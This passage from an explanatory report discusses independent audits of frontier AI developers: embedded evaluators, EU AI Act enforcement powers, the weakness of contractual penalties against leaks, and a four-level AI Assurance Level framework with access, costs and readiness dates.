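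Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a regulator chooses the examiners and can compel the bank to cooperate, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wanted assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but an open-ended one would in effect let OpenAI block publication.

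Some governments can now require developers to submit to outside evaluation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028.

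Beers and Toner asked for legal backing of this kind in 2025, because OpenMined's procedure let model owners refuse any request. Legal power gives the auditor access, but the Commission would still have to hide its questions from the developer and protect whatever it learned. It could do both by requiring the developer to accept a test in an enclave. Where no law applies, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as a reason for a less favorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

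The main objection to relying on contracts is that they cannot reveal an accidental leak. Suppose an engineer at the developer switches on extra logging to trace a fault, and the log records the institute's questions. Months later, another team adds old logs, including this one, to a training set. The developer has broken the contract without anyone intending or noticing it, and the institute sees only that the next model scores better.

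Penalties are also weak against deliberate breaches that are hard to detect. A penalty D deters a breach only if

p × D > G

where p is the chance of detection and G is what the developer gains. If the institute has a 1% chance of noticing, a penalty of €10 million deters only breaches worth less than €100,000. Raising D does nothing about accidents, because nobody weighs the penalty before making a mistake. Encrypting the questions, as in the Gemini pilots, guards against accidents too.

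### How much proof does each purpose need?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published with researchers from many other organisations in January 2026, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they provide in conclusions about the company as a whole. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Cost | Expected readiness |
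|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access for weeks or a few months, with some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access for months, internal records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access for years and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
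| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Strong technical evidence alone is not enough for a high AAL. The Gemini pilots belong at AAL-1 because the auditors had only black-box access to one small model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor correctly finds one product safe while the company runs a more dangerous model elsewhere.

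METR's position at Anthropic has much in common with AAL-2 and some features of AAL-3, but it does not include access to the model architecture, and AAL-3 requires full access. OpenAI's pilots go deeper than AAL-1 in places, but they are short and narrow, so it would be hard to draw AAL-2 conclusions about the whole company from them.

AAL-1 is enough for a business that wants to know whether a chatbot has obvious faults, because a mistake would do little harm and the developer has little reason to deceive the business. An insurer that covers losses from AI failures should ask for AAL-2, which can detect careless safety practices and cherry-picked results. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, suggests that insurers could make independent evaluation a condition of cover.

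Choosing a level is harder when the decision is whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, but at that level the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. A developer with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to deceive, so a regulator should want AAL-3 for this decision. Until AAL-3 is available, the regulator could combine an AAL-2 audit with a secret test in an enclave on hardware the developer does not control.

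Only AAL-4 is meant for parties that expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China under an agreement to limit dangerous training. Its methods include destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering, rewarding whistleblowers who report hidden computing power, and using several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers. The two governments would face the information barrier problem again, with thousands of AI servers instead of one small measuring device.
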